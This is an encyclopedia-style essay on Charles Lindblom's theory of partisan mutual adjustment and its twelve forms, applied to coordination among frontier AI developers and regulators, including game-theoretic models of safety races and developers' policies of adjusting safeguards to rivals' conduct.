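# Partisan mutual adjustment: coordination without a central coordinator, and what it implies for governing frontier AI

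## Background: Lindblom's idea of coordination without a coordinator

Partisan mutual adjustment is coordination that arises when decision-makers with different aims adapt to or influence one another, with no one in charge and no agreed common goal. The American political economist Charles E. Lindblom (1917–2018) developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to explain how a government as divided as that of the United States produces workable policy. He used the word "partisan" for any decision-maker who pursues their own aims without assuming that others share them. The term does not refer to party politics. A budget director, a farm lobby and a congressional subcommittee are all partisans, and so is a civil servant who wants only to serve the public but sees the public interest differently from other officials. Lindblom argued that partisans can fit their decisions together, often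 with better-informed results than a central coordinator would produce.

### Lindblom and the view he opposed

Lindblom worked between economics and political science, and was never quite at home in economics. According to *In Memoriam* (2018), the American Political Science Association's obituary, he grew up in Turlock, California, where his parents' grocery store went bankrupt in the Depression, and studied economics at Stanford and Chicago. The University of Minnesota, where some colleagues thought his interest in market socialism dangerously radical, dismissed him from a teaching post. Economists at Yale also found him too unorthodox, and he won tenure there only through a joint position based in the political science department. With the political scientist Robert Dahl he wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), which compared four ways of organizing a society: markets, hierarchy,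 bargaining and "polyarchy", their name for democracy as it exists in practice. His works on mutual adjustment followed, including the article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), *A Strategy of Decision* (1963) and *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), which gives the fullest account. In later books, including *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *Inquiry and Change* (1990), he turned to the power of business and the shaping of public opinion, and gave up some of his earlier confidence.

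Lindblom opposed the view, which was and still is close to common sense, that a complex policy needs agreed goals, a comprehensive survey of the options and a central decision. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) illustrated this view with proposals to reform the US federal budget. Reformers wanted the government to define its objectives clearly, to treat policies as alternative means to those objectives, and to consider all claims on the budget before settling any expenditure. Congress did almost none of this. Separate committees authorised programmes and appropriated the money for them, subcommittees studied fragments of the budget in isolation, and nobody enacted the budget as a whole. The reformers considered these habits defects. Lindblom replied that the reformers had not shown that the habits led to bad results, and had only judged Congress by how a sensible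 person is supposed to solve a small problem.

He thought the picture failed for large problems for two reasons. First, the budget document of the time ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and he doubted that any person or committee could know the material well enough to make the comparisons that a true overview requires. Dividing the work among subordinates helps only partly, because somebody at the top must still fit the parts together using reports that subordinates have reasons to distort. Second, people disagree about values. One legislator may want lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them only as a means to full employment. The two can vote for the same bill even though they could not agree on its purpose. Elections do not resolve such differences, because a vote for a candidate is weak evidence of what the voter wants on any single policy,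 and most budget choices never come up in a campaign.

Lindblom had argued in 1959 that officials instead proceed by small steps, comparing a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one and ignoring many of their consequences. The economist Abram Bergson, who commented on the 1961 paper in the same volume, doubted that this makes evaluation much easier. Even a modest measure has pervasive effects on what households can buy, so an official who wants to appraise it rationally already needs fairly extensive views on how to weigh one household's gains against another's. This objection is fair, but it leaves open whether officials must agree on those views, the question that came to occupy Lindblom.

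Lindblom reached this idea by considering the consequences that officials leave out of their decisions. If every agency ignores most of the effects of its decisions, small steps look reckless unless someone else attends to those effects. In an extract from his 1959 article, reprinted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), he argues that a value one agency neglects is often the chief concern of another, which acts as that value's "watchdog". His example was income distribution in the United States. No part of the government surveyed it as a whole. Farm groups, labour unions, school boards, tax authorities and the agencies for housing and health each dealt with the part that concerned them, and a policy on distribution emerged from their interactions. Whether small steps make sense therefore depends on how separate decisions affect one another, which no study of a single decision can reveal.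 In 1961 Lindblom presented the merits of this process as hypotheses and called for comparative research into when it does better or worse than central coordination.

### What this coordination does without

Lindblom liked to begin with examples from everyday life. Kolderie's *Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (1983) records a talk at the University of Minnesota in which Lindblom described people walking quickly towards each other on a busy pavement. They pass without injury, although nobody tells them where to step. Each walker watches the other's course, shifts a little, sees the other shift, and corrects again if necessary.

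*Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr, 1994) begins its analysis by quoting a sentence from Lindblom's *The Intelligence of Democracy*. In it, Lindblom says that people can coordinate without a coordinator, without a dominant common purpose, and without rules that fully prescribe their relations to each other. Walkers on a pavement do this. No marshal directs them, and they are going to different places for different reasons. They may have a custom of keeping to one side, but it does not settle who gives way to a pram or how wide a berth to leave. Lindblom's wording allows that people who adjust to one another may share some purposes or obey some rules, but the purposes need not dominate and the rules need not be complete.

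The example of two walkers on a pavement proves that coordination without a coordinator is possible, but leaves open how well it works when the parties want incompatible things. Both walkers want to avoid a collision, each can see what the other is doing, and they risk only a bruise. Agencies disputing a budget have opposed interests, see much less of what the others are doing, and can do lasting damage.

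Lindblom (1965, p. 154) defines a set of decisions as coordinated if adjustments have been made in it such that the harm any one decision does to the others is "to a degree and in some frequency avoided, reduced, counterbalanced, or outweighed". *The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters 2020) notes that this has become a standard definition. The condition is very weak, so showing that decisions meet it falls well short of showing that they are coordinated well. It sets no threshold, so a set of decisions may qualify although most of the harm remains. Because harm may be merely "outweighed", one party can simply lose, provided that the benefits elsewhere are larger. The definition also considers only harm to other decisions in the set, so it leaves out people who are affected but decide nothing, unless some participant takes up their cause. A central planner's work can meet the condition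 as easily as mutual adjustment can, which makes the definition useful for comparing the two.

Two terms from economics help describe the gap. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone other than the decision-maker, who therefore has no direct reason to consider it. One example Lindblom gives is a highway programme that, years later, leads people to go driving on Sundays when churches want them at services. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

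Parties who adjust to one another may settle into such an equilibrium even if it is not a good one. In *Coordination in the History of Economics*, Klein and Orsborn describe drivers whose cars are suited to driving on the right. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left, and 0 if they choose differently. Once everybody drives on the left, the worse arrangement persists because nobody can gain by switching alone. Klein and Orsborn call this meshing of actions mutual coordination, and distinguish it from the good order of a whole chain of activities as an observer might judge it. When firms collude, for example, their actions mesh better than before, but the wider economy may be worse arranged. Lindblom's larger claim, that mutual adjustment often yields better policy, is about that wider kind of order, so evidence that the parties' actions mesh is not enough to support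 it.

### Neighbouring ideas

The opposite of mutual adjustment is central coordination, in which one person or one closely cooperating group surveys the decisions and fits them together. Coordination is still central when a minister divides a problem among five departments and then reconciles their proposals. In the talk that Kolderie reported, Lindblom rejected the word "decentralisation" because it still implies a centre. He still saw a role for government design, and told the same audience that the rules of a legislature or a market need planning and occasional change. In 1961 he had even suggested sometimes giving closely connected problems to separate agencies on purpose, so that the agencies would have to adjust to each other. The usual advice is to give such problems to a single agency.

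Lindblom took part of the idea from Michael Polanyi, a theorist of science and social order who had written about "mutual adjustment" since the early 1940s. Polanyi was interested in problems with too many interdependent centres for exact calculation. Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) quotes a passage from his *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) that describes how to approximate a solution by dealing with one centre at a time while treating the others as fixed, then moving on to the next. As Lindblom summarised it, the rounds continue until no centre needs to adjust. Polanyi (1967) compared science to assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle in the shortest possible time. Each scientist responds to what the others have already achieved, much as a helper at the puzzle looks at the pieces already in place.

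Polanyi's centres, like people working on a jigsaw, recognise a common problem and want it solved. Lindblom's partisans apply different criteria, care about different things, and may not recognise any common problem or cooperate at all. The contrast is clearer for science than for Polanyi's work as a whole. Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, shows that Polanyi also counted common law and competitive markets as orders of this kind, and thought the adjustment worked differently in each. Judges consult earlier decisions, businesses compete, and scientists do both. Producers who compete for profit have no shared problem to solve. Lindblom saw this difficulty and remarked that Polanyi "perhaps wavers" on the assumption of a common problem. Lindblom dropped that assumption openly and applied the idea to government, where the parties often know that they disagree.

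The market is a special case of mutual adjustment, and the one Lindblom admired most. In a 2000 interview reproduced in Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he described two grain farmers, one in North Dakota and one in Kansas, whose behaviour the market links even though neither knows the other exists. Much of that coordination happens through prices. When two agencies dispute a river basin, no price shows what each side would give up, so they rely on argument, threats, promises and the power to obstruct, which are among the forms of adjustment Lindblom went on to classify. Good results in markets therefore only indirectly support the case for mutual adjustment in politics.

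Polycentric governance, finally, is governance by several partly independent centres of authority, none of which commands the rest. The term describes how authority is distributed, whereas mutual adjustment is a process by which decisions become coordinated. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Independent centres may ignore one another or follow an agreed plan instead of adjusting to each other. Mutual adjustment also occurs within a single hierarchy, between bureaus that answer to the same president, and among companies and pressure groups that hold no public authority.

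### Who decides about frontier AI

No single body decides how the most capable AI systems are built and used. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, choose what to train, which tests to run, when to release a model and to whom. National agencies evaluate models, control exports of advanced chips, and apply older laws on competition and consumer protection to new products. American states and the US Congress may both legislate on the same companies, and the European Union's AI Act binds developers from outside Europe who sell there. Courts rule on copyright, liability for harm and whether an agency has exceeded its powers, but only when somebody brings a case. National governments negotiate with one another, restrict one another's access to hardware and compete for investment, with no world authority above them.

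Most of these bodies are partisans in Lindblom's sense. A developer wants revenue and a technical lead, and perhaps safety as well; a security agency wants national advantage; a state legislature answers to its own voters. But their decisions constantly affect one another. One company's release date alters its rivals' plans, and a rule in one large market can change a product everywhere. Each body also relies on a good deal of central coordination internally, since a chief executive can order a launch delayed and a minister can overrule an agency. Lindblom expected such mixtures. He answered "Of course" when a questioner in 1983 suggested that most real situations combine central coordination with mutual adjustment.

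Lindblom was less optimistic about mutual adjustment between nations. He wrote in 1961 that whether mutual adjustment is more coercive than central coordination depends on the rules the parties play by, and he gave relations between nations as an example of rules under which it can lead to violence.

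## The twelve forms of adjustment

Lindblom classified forms of mutual adjustment by whether partisans quietly adapt to one another or try to change what the others do. He published a short classification in 1961 and a much longer one in 1965, most of it derived from the first.

### Three types in 1961

In 1961 Lindblom named three types of adjustment: atomistic, deferential and strategic. He took the word "atomistic" from the textbook model of a perfectly competitive market, in which no seller considers how its sales affect the others. A group acts atomistically when it ignores the effects of its decisions on another group, whether or not it knows about them. For example, supporters of a highway programme can ignore its effects on wildlife conservationists. The conservationists then revise their own plans in response to their changed circumstances, which may disturb another group in turn.

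Decision-makers who act deferentially avoid any policy that would constrain or harm another group, and pursue their aims through the options that remain. Some members of Congress drop proposals that would challenge the President's programme, and the President leaves certain matters to a congressional coalition. Lindblom attributed this deference partly to settled understandings about who decides what, and partly to fear of retaliation.

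Lindblom classed all the ways decision-makers manipulate one another as "strategic". In partisan discussion they use only words. A senator who wants lower taxes may try to win over a colleague who favours high spending by pointing to convenient facts, or by appealing to the colleague's values even if the senator doesn't share them. In bargaining they exchange threats and promises. Lindblom's example was the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, which came out of promises the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau made to each other. Decision-makers can also injure or forestall one another directly, which requires no communication, and the injured party may never learn who did it. A group with no hold over an opponent can work through an ally, for example by getting the President to dismiss the head of an agency that stands in its way.

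These labels apply to relationships, so a group may ignore one neighbour, defer to another and bargain with a third at the same time. The types also require different amounts of agreement. Atomistic and deferential adjustment can produce a policy that nobody has agreed to, because each party chooses only its own course. When discussion or bargaining succeeds, the parties agree on a policy, though not always on its purpose.

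### Twelve forms in 1965

In *The Intelligence of Democracy*, Lindblom replaced the three types with twelve forms in two classes. In adaptive adjustment, a decision-maker fits in with others without trying to make them respond. In manipulated adjustment, the decision-maker tries to induce a response. *Kako shvatiti inkrementalizam?* (Petković 2007), a Croatian study of Lindblom's thought, calls the two classes passive and active. "Active" avoids the hint of trickery in "manipulated", so it better suits a class that includes honest argument as well as bluff.

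Atomistic adjustment became parametric adjustment, in which a decision-maker treats the decisions of others as parameters, or fixed quantities. Under the definition that Scharpf and Mohr quote in full, decision-maker X adjusts to what Y has already decided and to what X expects Y to decide. X does not try to induce a response from Y "as a recognized condition of making his own decision effective", and gives no weight to the consequences for Y. X may forecast what Y is going to do anyway, but does not ask the much harder question of how Y would react to X's own move. Scharpf and Mohr stress that X therefore needs to understand only the present state of affairs and what its own options would bring, not Y's preferences or plans.

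Lindblom also loosened the definition of deferential adjustment. His 1961 version excluded any policy that would hurt another group, and few policies of any size could meet that condition. In the 1965 version, X only has to avoid knowingly causing more than trivial harm to Y's values, as Y perceives them at the time. X does not aim to benefit Y. X can therefore defer in good faith and still cause harm, either by misjudging what Y cares about or because Y has not yet noticed that it has an interest at stake.

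Calculated adjustment lies between these two. X considers the effects on Y but will impose some harm if its own gain is large enough. Scharpf and Mohr mention it only in a footnote, as a mixed form of less theoretical interest, but it probably describes much ordinary official behaviour.

The other nine forms make up the manipulated class and largely subdivide the old strategic type. Scharpf and Mohr found Lindblom's definitions of the negotiated forms "neither particularly original nor very systematic", and the boundaries between several forms in the table below are loose.

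| Form | What the decision-maker does | Seeks a response? | Needs communication? | What the parties must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptive** | | | | |
| Parametric adjustment | Takes others' decisions as given, chooses what suits itself and ignores the effects on them | No | No | The present situation and the results of one's own options |
| Deferential adjustment | Chooses only what does not knowingly harm the other's interests, trifles aside | No | No, though asking helps | What the other values, as the other sees it |
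| Calculated adjustment | Weighs harm to the other against its own gain | No | No | Roughly how much the other would lose |
| **Manipulated** | | | | |
| Negotiation | Talks with the other to reach a decision both accept, by any mix of means | Yes | Yes | One's own limits and something of the other's |
| Bargaining | Makes conditional threats and promises | Yes | Yes | What the other wants or fears, and whether the threat or promise is believable |
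| Partisan discussion | Argues for its own position from facts and the other's values | Yes | Yes | What the other believes and cares about |
| Compensation | Offers to make good the other's loss in return for consent | Yes | Yes | The size of the loss and what would cover it |
| Reciprocity | Calls in a past favour, or does one in the hope of a return | Yes | Usually, but it can be tacit | Who has done what for whom |
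| Authoritative prescription | Issues an instruction of a kind that the other routinely obeys | Yes | Yes, in one direction | What the order requires and how far the authority extends |
| Unconditional manipulation | Changes the other's circumstances outright, with no conditions attached | Yes | No | How the other will react to the change |
| Prior decision | Acts first, so that the other has to adapt | Yes | The other must learn of the decision | How the other will respond |
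| Indirect manipulation | Gets a third party to influence the other | Yes | With the third party only | Who has a hold over the other, and what would move them |

### One release date and one reporting rule

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer, X, plans to release a new model in March. A regulator, Y, is drafting a rule on how quickly developers must report serious incidents once a model is in use. X wants revenue and a relaxed reporting deadline. Y wants to hear about failures early and has a small staff.

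If X adjusts parametrically, it reads the draft, expects the final rule in June, and keeps its March launch date because the rule will not yet apply. It does not consider the trouble an unregulated launch will cause Y. If X adjusts deferentially, it learns that Y's staff will spend March testing their new reporting website and moves the launch to April to avoid interrupting them. It asks for nothing in return and may not mention the reason. If X adjusts by calculation, it also sees the problem but decides that losing a whole month of sales is too much. It launches in the last week of March, which spares Y most of the disruption.

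Now suppose that X wants to influence the rule and opens negotiations with Y. X bargains when it offers to wait until April if Y allows fifteen days for each report, and threatens otherwise to launch in March and challenge the rule in court. It uses partisan discussion when it presents evidence that reports filed within a day are mostly false alarms, which would overwhelm Y's small staff. X is worried about the cost of the reports, but it chooses an argument that matters to Y. Y can offer compensation in the form of free technical help to offset the expense of a short deadline, if X drops its objections. X can appeal to reciprocity by reminding Y that last year X voluntarily handed over data that Y badly needed for a report to the legislature.

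The remaining forms do not require the two sides to agree. Y uses authoritative prescription if it issues the rule under its statute and expects X to comply. X manipulates Y unconditionally if it hires away Y's two best engineers. Y can then no longer process rapid reports and lengthens the deadline itself, perhaps without suspecting that X intended this. X makes a prior decision if it launches early with software that compiles incidents into monthly summaries, expecting Y to write the rule around the existing system. X manipulates Y indirectly if it persuades the legislator who oversees Y's budget to ask for a longer deadline.

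### Where the lines blur

An outsider often cannot tell which form of adjustment has occurred. If X releases its model in March and Y later softens the draft rule, X may have taken the draft as given, which is parametric adjustment, or tried to make Y change it, which is prior decision. Lindblom distinguishes the two by X's intent, and X has an obvious reason to present pressure as adaptation. The best evidence is usually an action that makes sense only if X expected Y to give way. If X rushed the launch before finishing its own tests, or bought a reporting system useful only under the softened rule, it was probably counting on a response.

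Scharpf and Mohr describe prior decision as a less short-sighted variant of parametric adjustment, and point out that moving first helps in some situations and hurts in others. It helps when there are several equilibria. Suppose X prefers monthly summaries and Y prefers a separate report on each incident, but both care more about using the same format than about which one it is. Whoever commits first gets its preferred format, because the other does better by matching it than by holding out. Moving first hurts when one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. For example, if an inspector announces which of two offices she will visit, anyone with something to hide can move it to the other office.

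The first move can matter even if a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. Scharpf and Mohr also say that the first move is irrelevant in such games, but a small example shows otherwise. The first number in each cell is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

| | Y adopts a strict rule | Y adopts a light rule |
|---|---|---|
| X releases in March | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
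| X releases in June | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

X does better releasing in March whichever rule Y adopts, and Y's best response to a March release is the strict rule, so the only equilibrium is a March release under the strict rule, with a payoff of 2 for X. But if X first binds itself to June, Y prefers the light rule and X gets 3. This gain depends on X being unable to change its mind. Once Y has adopted the light rule, X would like to go back to March and get 4, and a regulator who foresees this will keep the rule strict. A press release announcing a June launch would not be enough to bind X, but a contract with heavy penalties for launching earlier might be.

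Deference is similarly hard to separate from bargaining. Scharpf and Mohr list several conditions that lead decision-makers to respect one another's interests, including legal protection, vetoes, sympathy and the expectation of retaliation. When X holds back because it expects Y to retaliate, X is deferring, but we could equally say that Y has made a successful threat without stating it.

Compensation is best treated as one kind of bargaining, since an offer to pay for consent is a conditional promise. Petković reports that Lindblom, in a 1955 essay for the RAND Corporation, used "bargaining" for everything from naked threats to polite conversation, including bluffing and trading favours. By 1961 Lindblom had confined the word to threats and promises, a narrower sense that still covers payments for consent.

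### Why a command is on the list

Authoritative prescription seems out of place among the twelve forms. A regulator who issues a binding rule is giving an order, while mutual adjustment is supposed to be coordination with no one in charge. Petković describes bargaining, which Lindblom put at the heart of politics, as a horizontal relationship and the opposite of hierarchical command.

Lindblom's definition of authority explains part of this. In Petković's account, he regarded authority as a routine permission to control: superiors give orders and subordinates obey, whether or not anyone considers the orders justified. Those who grant this permission can also limit or withdraw it. X obeys Y's rules on incident reports because its lawyers treat them as binding, but it would not obey an instruction from Y to replace its chief executive. Even on incident reports, X can read the rule narrowly,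 contest it in court or lobby to have the statute amended. Y knows this and will probably draft a rule that X is likely to follow, so the two have been adjusting to each other before Y issues any order.

Petković thinks this view of authority is mistaken, because any stable relationship of command needs some legitimacy, whether it comes from attachment, interest, tradition or reasoned justification. He also objects to Lindblom's example of Germans who obeyed the Nazi authorities while detesting them, since that regime did mostly have legitimacy. But he concedes that this makes little difference to Lindblom's analysis of how social mechanisms work. That seems right for classification, because whether Y's rule is an authoritative prescription depends only on whether X will routinely comply. Legitimacy matters more for predicting whether X will keep complying when the rule becomes burdensome.

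The other part of the explanation is that people with authority are usually partisans themselves. Y has a mandate to learn about incidents and uses its powers to do so, much as X uses its control over the release date. Other partisans can borrow authority, as when the group got the President to dismiss an agency head. Lindblom thought that the higher an official's position, the more bargaining the work involves. According to Petković, Lindblom also thought that even Hitler's and Stalin's regimes could not do without bargaining.

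This reasoning needs a limit. If every command counted as mutual adjustment, no evidence could favour central coordination, because all its successes would be credited to mutual adjustment. The limit follows from the definition of central coordination. Suppose a minister reviews X's release date, Y's draft rule and the plans of every other developer, and then orders all of them to follow a single timetable. She is coordinating centrally, although Y also gives orders. Y orders X to file reports because Y is responsible for reports, and leaves sales and the courts' workload to others. Many real cases fall between the regulator and the minister, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

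### Regrouping the negotiated forms

Scharpf and Mohr call the manipulated class "extremely heterogeneous", and the complaint is fair. Lindblom distinguished bargaining from discussion by the means the parties use, but he defined prior decision by its timing and indirect manipulation by the route the influence takes. The forms therefore overlap. For example, if X threatens to close an office in a legislator's district unless she presses Y, X is bargaining with her and indirectly manipulating Y at the same time.

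Scharpf and Mohr set aside authoritative prescription and unconditional manipulation as direct and indirect forms of hierarchical control. They remark that Lindblom would have written a different book if he had thought hierarchy was generally efficient. But their description of unconditional manipulation seems too narrow. A developer that hires away a regulator's engineers has no authority over the regulator, and many of the groups that Lindblom described in 1961 as crippling one another directly had no authority over one another either.

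They propose a new classification for the forms that involve negotiation. It has four types, based on how much the outcome depends on creating something of value, such as a better solution than anyone has yet proposed, and how much the parties disagree about dividing the benefits and costs.

| | Division matters little | Division matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Creating value matters little** | Negative coordination | Bargaining |
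| **Creating value matters a lot** | Problem solving | Positive coordination |

In negative coordination, one side makes a definite proposal and the other accepts or refuses it. Y might send X a finished rule and ask only whether X objects. Since a refusal ends the matter, neither side has much reason to hide its motives. Negative coordination overlaps with deferential adjustment, but a purely deferential Y would only try to foresee X's objections, without asking.

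Bargaining, in Scharpf and Mohr's sense, means dividing something that already exists. Their examples include wages and the price of a particular house. If X wants fifteen days to report an incident and Y wants two, they look for a number in between. Unlike negative coordination, bargaining can save a proposal that would otherwise leave one side worse off, because the side that gains can compensate the other for accepting it. But both sides have an incentive to misstate how much the outcome is worth to them.

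In problem solving, the parties set aside how to divide the gains and look for the best joint result. X and Y might work together on a reporting form that takes less time to fill in and gives Y more information. Lindblom called this kind of exchange cooperative discussion and considered it marginal in practice. Scharpf and Mohr disagree, observing that partners in a joint venture often settle the division of profits by contract beforehand so that they can cooperate freely afterwards. Uncertainty about who will gain can also make cooperation easier. Telecommunications committees found it fairly easy to agree on standards for technologies that nobody had yet introduced, but extremely hard once rival products were on sale.

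Positive coordination requires the parties to devise a solution and agree on how to divide its benefits at the same time. Scharpf had studied it with Renate Mayntz in the German federal bureaucracy, where task forces drawn from several ministries had to develop new policies while each member defended the interests of a home department. X and Y would face the same difficulty if they tried to design a confidential channel for reporting near-misses while still settling who would pay for it and what Y could do with the information. X must tell Y frankly where its systems fail for the channel to be designed well, but it would rather withhold that information to get good terms. If only one side is frank, the other can exploit what it learns.

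## Parametric adjustment and the race among AI developers

Parametric adjustment demands less of decision-makers than any other form on Lindblom's list. Under his definition (1965, p. 37), one decision-maker takes another's decisions as given and ignores how its own decisions affect the other, so it needs no meetings or goodwill. Frontier developers can adjust to one another this way by reading each other's announcements. If the results were generally good, developers would need little coordination from anyone else.

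### Hindsight in place of foresight

Game theorists usually assume that each player predicts how the others will reply. Lindblom thought that decision-makers could manage without such predictions if they moved often enough, because every move soon becomes a fact that others can take into account. He described "a rapid succession of 'pasts'" (p. 39) to which each new decision can adapt. A developer that guesses wrongly about a rival's launch can correct its own plans after the launch. Lindblom concluded that the outcome need not be chaos, and that the parties may reach a workable arrangement through "successive approximation" (p. 40).

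Scharpf and Mohr accept that this can happen but see two gaps in the argument. The parties stop adjusting only at a Nash equilibrium, which they become less likely to reach as their number grows. Any equilibrium they do reach may also be a bad one. Nothing in the definition guarantees that the parties are moving toward a good outcome, although the word "approximation" suggests it. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists and manufacturers settled on by adapting to one another's earlier choices, and which then kept out better layouts.

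### Two games played in turn

Two small games with invented payoffs show how much the results of parametric adjustment depend on the situation. In the first, developers A and B each need a format for their AI agents to identify themselves to websites. Each prefers its own design but cares more about having a common format. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
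|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's format | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Suppose A's product is ready first and A adopts its own format. B takes that choice as given. B would get 1 from using its own format and 3 from using A's, so it adopts A's. Both do better than they would with mismatched formats, and neither has a reason to change. If both developers had already built their own formats, whichever moved next would switch and get 3. They need to take turns, because if both switched at once they would swap formats and still not match.

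Scharpf and Mohr think parametric adjustment is the best method for games of this kind, since negotiators can easily get stuck on whose standard to choose. They cite Philipp Genschel's study of the committees that set standards for international telecommunications. The committees had overlapping responsibilities and memberships, so everyone involved knew that their decisions affected one another. Nobody merged the committees or set up liaison bodies between them. Whichever committee was further ahead defined its standard, and the others took it into account in their later work. The resulting patchwork of standards was highly coordinated.

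In the second game, A and B decide how thoroughly to test a new model before release.

| | B tests slowly | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers begin by testing slowly. A takes B's slow testing as given and hurries, which raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 and cuts B's to 1. B then takes A's haste as given and hurries too, which raises its own payoff to 2 and cuts A's to 2. If A went back to slow testing now, it would get only 1, so it keeps hurrying. Each step benefited the developer that took it, yet both end with 2 instead of 3. Hindsight doesn't help, because neither developer was mistaken about what the other had done. The loss comes from each developer's effect on the other, which parametric adjustment leaves out by definition. Scharpf and Mohr give a real example from labour relations, in which competing unions adjusted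 to one another and produced spirals of inflation.

They add that far-sighted players would do no better. That is true if one developer can make a last move, for instance by releasing a model that captures the market before a rival can respond, but it is not generally true if each developer can always answer the other. If A expects B to hurry in reply, A should compare 3 with 2 rather than with 4, and may decide to keep testing slowly. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how soon developers notice and answer each other's moves.

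### A model of the race

Many writers on AI believe that developers are in the testing game. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a developer that announces a breakthrough pressures the others to respond with their own releases, and they often cut planned safety evaluations short. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers move twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each model before it is replaced. These arguments are about incentives, and their strength depends on how many developers there are, what those developers know and how much they mind losing.

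*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of these influences. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more to who wins, and a team improves its chances only a little by reducing safety.

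In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because its own victory is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e). On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, an expected cost of ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when se/µ equals 1/n, which gives

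s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by making victory riskier. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium directly, but they also suggest that teams might reach it in practice by each reducing its safety a little in response to the others, then a little more. This is the successive approximation Lindblom described, and here the result may be very dangerous.

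Their most surprising finding concerns information. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but the smaller its lead over the second team, the more it must cut safety to win. Public knowledge of capabilities can still be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even reduce the risk when skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

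### Models in which rivals can respond

Several later models keep the idea of a race but change the assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses an evolutionary model and supports the finding on the number of developers. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that ignores safety and then beats the careful ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having developers promise to share extreme profits. A developer that would receive some of its rival's profits has less to fear from losing, so the promise should work much like lower enmity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Separating them is useful because a developer without rivals could still be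 impatient.

A more basic limitation of the 2013 model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to a rival cutting corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk per unit of time, called the hazard, can grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

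Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. They therefore do at least as well by pacing together only if the hazard of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the firms are in the testing game only if the hazard is at least 5% a year. Below that level, both would rather race together. The public might well disagree, since this calculation counts only the firms' own lost profit from a disaster.

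Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low and is not an equilibrium when the hazard is high. In between, firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both favour pacing. Under pacing, a leader may pause once it is far enough above the threshold, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up.

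Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the older result on information. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away from joint restraint more attractive. The two results are compatible. When teams choose only once, knowing a rival's strength helps them decide how much risk to take. When they can keep adjusting, it also lets them respond to a rival that speeds up, and a rival that expects this response may not speed up at all. Frontier developers repeatedly release models and revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to their situation, unless one advance is so large that nobody can respond to it. A duty to disclose capabilities looks much better under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions than under those of the 2013 paper.

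### Safeguards tied to rivals' conduct

Some developers have written parametric adjustment into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would still keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* that August. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports a similar provision at Anthropic, which allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

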